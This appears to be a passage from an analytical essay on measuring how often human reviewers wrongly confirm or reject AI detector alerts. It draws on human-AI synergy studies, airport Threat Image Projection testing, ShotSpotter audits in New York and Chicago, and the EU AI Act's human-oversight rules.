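Alert review is probably like the bird-picture task, because the person is more accurate than the AI. In the running example, about 8 per cent of the detector's alerts are correct, while the fallible reviewer judges about 95 per cent of them correctly. But the meta-analysis has little direct evidence on alert review. In more than 95 per cent of the systems it covers, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance, as an alert system does when software scans and a person checks. Their average effect was positive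 (g = 0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a loss. The analysis also excludes tasks that either the person or the AI couldn't do alone, such as watching a million clips a day.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis with newer studies, using AI agents to find and read the papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The new interval, from −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps the old one, so this isn't good evidence that the losses have grown.

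The update covers only generative AI and excludes simple classifiers, so it supports the earlier result but doesn't revise it for detectors. It links dividing the work between people and AI to better combined results, though the researchers call that analysis exploratory. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

Another criticism is that the experiments neglect human learning. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the studies in the 2024 analysis and argues that this neglect leads researchers to underestimate what people and AI can do together. This fits the earlier experiment with faulty products, in which students gained much more from a good aid when they got feedback after each decision. A fair test of reviewers should therefore let them practise with feedback first.

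### Hidden tests in airport baggage

Airports have long tested screeners during live work with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional threats to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners whether they caught them. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message also appears if the screener reports a threat where the software added none. The reported object could then be a real weapon.

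The tests measure the screener's *hit rate*, the share of projected threats she catches. This is the r in the earlier threshold rule, and organisations otherwise have to guess it. The tests can also show how the hit rate changes during a shift. The EU allows screeners to inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, but little is known about how their performance changes over that time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. An airport could compare hit rates in the first and last five minutes of these sessions.

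A high hit rate can mislead if the fake threats are easy to recognise as fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images look artificial, which may undermine the test. A screener could then catch every fake by its odd edges and still miss real knives. The hit rate also depends on which images are used, because a gun is harder to recognise when it lies at an unusual angle or under other objects. Two airports with different image libraries therefore can't compare their hit rates directly.

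Small samples also give imprecise hit rates. If a screener catches 9 of 10 projected threats, her true hit rate could plausibly be from 60 to 98 per cent. If she catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to between 83 and 94 per cent. An airport that disciplined screeners over a single week's results would punish some of them for bad luck.

Testing screeners can also change how well they perform. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace this idea back at least to 1964, when Broadbent wrote that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make factory inspectors and people monitoring radar more efficient. If the tests do keep screeners alert, the hit rate describes their work while the tests are running and may fall once the airport stops them.

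An organisation that reviews gun alerts would need to seed test alerts with pictures of guns, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject alerts, and with pictures of umbrellas and clarinets, to measure how often they wrongly confirm them. Both kinds of picture should be as blurred and badly lit as those in the detector's real alerts. The software must stop confirmed tests from reaching the police without revealing to reviewers beforehand that they are tests. The organisation needs to check this safeguard carefully, since a fault could send armed officers to respond to a test or hold back an alert about a real gun.

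Seeded alerts test only the reviewer, because they bypass the detector and go straight into the review queue. To test both, someone has to stage the event itself, as the police officer at Willesden Green did when he walked around the station with a machete.

### Checking what reviewers rejected

Seeded alerts show how reviewers handle artificial cases. To test how they handle real ones, an organisation can have a second reviewer judge past alerts without knowing the first verdict. The sample should include both confirmed and rejected alerts, because a reviewer who knows that a colleague rejected them all will expect to find nothing.

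In the running example, the reviewer rejects 959 alerts a day, of which 9 show guns. Rechecking a week's rejections would take about 56 hours. An equally good second reviewer who made independent mistakes would find about 57 of the week's 63 missed guns, but would also mark about 330 harmless objects as guns. A third person, or evidence from the scene, would have to settle nearly 400 disagreements. Rechecking a random tenth of the rejections would take less than six hours and turn up about six guns, enough to show a problem but not to measure it precisely.

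Comparing the results of two independent reviewers also gives an estimate of how many guns both missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a day's alerts contain 90 guns. Each reviewer correctly identifies 81, and 73 of these are the same guns. The second reviewer has then found 73 of the first one's 81, or about 90 per cent. If she found the same share of all the guns, the total is 81 × 81 / 73, or about 90, which is correct. But if blurred guns fool both reviewers, they might agree on 78. The estimate then falls to 84, which leaves out the six guns that both missed. High agreement can therefore mean that both reviewers are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

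None of this finds a gun that raised no alert. For that, the organisation has to sample unflagged clips or rely on outside reports.

### One month of gunshot alerts

An organisation's choice of denominator can matter more than any of these methods. Gunshot detection is a good example because a vendor, its auditors and two cities have all published figures.

ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses microphones around a city to pick up loud bangs. Software discards sounds that clearly aren't gunfire and works out where the others came from. A company employee then listens to the recording, looks at the waveform, and either dismisses the sound or sends the police an alert. The company aims to do all this within 60 seconds. Geoffrey Morrison, a scientist who specialises in forensic voice recognition, told the Associated Press that this doesn't give people much time and that pressure makes mistakes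 more likely.

SoundThinking claims that the system is 97 per cent accurate and has a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. It commissioned a consultancy to check this. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) gives an accuracy of 97.63 per cent for 2022, and says that clients reported no gunfire after 0.36 per cent of alerts. (This is closer to one minus precision than to the false positive rate defined earlier, since the company can't count every harmless bang that its software ignored.)

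Both figures depend on clients reporting errors. If officers find nothing and nobody tells the company, the alert counts as correct. Edgeworth tested for this by removing the tenth of clients that reported least, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But if nearly all clients leave most errors unreported, removing that tenth will change little.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* used police records instead. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 to be unfounded (firecrackers, for example) and could not confirm the other 771. These counts can support very different claims:

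| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Confirmed, as a share of all alerts | 122 / 940 = 13% |
| Confirmed, as a share of alerts with a clear outcome | 122 / 169 = 72% |
| All except unfounded, as a share of all alerts | 893 / 940 = 95% |

The first calculation treats every unconfirmed alert as false, the second leaves them out, and the third treats them all as real. Even the third is hard to reconcile with the vendor's figure. If only 0.36 per cent of New York's alerts had been false, police would have found three or four unfounded alerts that month, but they found 47. One month in one city may be unusual, but police may also have recorded many false alerts that they never reported to the company.

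The police department's contract uses another formula. It divides the number of alerts sent by the sum of those alerts, the shootings the sensors missed, and the shootings that the software or a reviewer wrongly dismissed. False alerts therefore raise the score. Manhattan had 105 alerts and 30 known misses in February 2022, for a score of 78 per cent. Another 165 alerts, all of them false, would have raised the score to the target of 90 per cent. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* describes this as a significant incentive to over-report, though the audit doesn't show that the company acted on it.

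The number of misses is also uncertain, because the contract counts only those that police learn about in some other way. SoundThinking cites a police estimate that 75 to 80 per cent of shots fired in New York are not reported to 911. If police learned of only a fifth of the missed shootings, Manhattan's 30 counted misses would become 150, and the score would fall to 41 per cent even if every alert was real.

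The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) counted 50,176 alerts over 17 months, all of which a company reviewer had confirmed. Police recorded a likely gun-related crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1 per cent of all alerts and 10.9 per cent of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. The count isn't directly comparable with New York's, because it includes illegal gun possession and keeps alerts tagged as duplicates, which the New York auditors removed.

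These figures describe the software and the reviewers together, so none of them isolates the reviewers' contribution. The closest is the count of shootings that the sensors picked up but the software or a reviewer wrongly dismissed, which made up 57 of Manhattan's 213 known misses in 2022. To judge the reviewers, an auditor would need the software's first classification of each sound, the reviewer's verdict and the best available evidence of what happened.

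### Why "unconfirmed" does not mean "false"

Officers can arrive at the scene of a real shooting and find no trace of it. In its reply to the audit, SoundThinking (2024) points out that revolvers don't eject their casings, that casings can stay inside a car, and that people who fire guns may pick them up. A bullet may hit nobody, and witnesses may refuse to talk. The police department adds that most alerts come in the evening or early morning, when officers have little access to private cameras. The department doesn't track whether detectives later confirm a shooting that patrol officers couldn't.

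The company argues that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. That goes too far, because an officer who searches and finds nothing has some reason to doubt that anyone fired a gun. How much reason depends on how often a search finds evidence when the shooting is real. If every confirmation is correct, then

Precision = share of alerts confirmed / share of real shootings that police can confirm

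With 13 per cent of alerts confirmed, precision is 26 per cent if police can confirm half of real shootings, and 65 per cent if they can confirm a fifth. For 90 per cent of alerts to be real, police would have to fail to confirm about six in every seven shootings. That failure rate would be high, but nobody has published the actual rate, so it can't be ruled out. Some confirmations may also be wrong, since the auditors accepted a 911 call as confirmation and a caller can mistake fireworks for gunfire.

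A city could test the reviewers better by safely firing live rounds and setting off fireworks at recorded times and places, without warning them. Experts could also listen to unconfirmed alerts mixed with recordings of known gunfire and fireworks. SoundThinking sent the comptroller recordings of unconfirmed alerts that it says are obviously gunshots, but the company chose these examples itself and had reason to pick convincing ones. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) argues that the company has largely skipped proper validation testing, and Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) criticise the lack of independent review.

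Precision also doesn't measure what the alerts add to the 911 calls that police already get. Of the 122 confirmed shootings, 33 had no matching 911 call. The true share of unreported gunfire may be higher, because a call is one of the ways to confirm an alert. Officers reached the scene 1 minute 38 seconds sooner after an alert than after a 911 call about outdoor shots. The comparison starts when police receive the alert or call, so it excludes the 43 seconds the company took on average to send an alert and the time a witness took to call.

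But police spent about 427 hours that month on unconfirmed and unfounded alerts, or twice that if officers worked in pairs. Not all of that time was wasted if some of the unconfirmed alerts were real.

### What EU law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

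The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd with a watchlist. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Such a rule would have prohibited the Met's practice of stopping people when officers in the van disagreed about a match. But the Act's rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, so some police forces may never have to follow it. It also doesn't cover a gun detector that identifies nobody.

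The EU has also postponed these duties until December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and until August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often reviewers are wrong, and it sets no maximum error rate. Article 15 requires providers to state the system's accuracy, but that figure can describe the software alone. The two-person rule doesn't explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first one's verdict, though "separately" could imply it. The EDPS recommends Threat Image Projection as a model, but this is only advice. An organisation could therefore meet the wording of Article 14 without finding out how many true alerts its reviewers reject.

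### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that reviewers reject | Whether they approve everything | Whether the rejections are right |
| Errors that customers report | Mistakes that someone noticed and reported | All other mistakes |
| Share of alerts confirmed at the scene | How often responders find evidence | Real events that leave no evidence, and all misses |
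| Hit rate on seeded test alerts | How often reviewers catch known targets | Detector misses, and real targets unlike the test pictures |
| Blind second review of rejected alerts | Reviewer misses | Detector misses, and mistakes both reviewers make |
| Average time from event to responder | The usual delay | The slowest alerts |
| Same stored clips with and without a reviewer | What the reviewer adds | Stress, fatigue and failures after the verdict |
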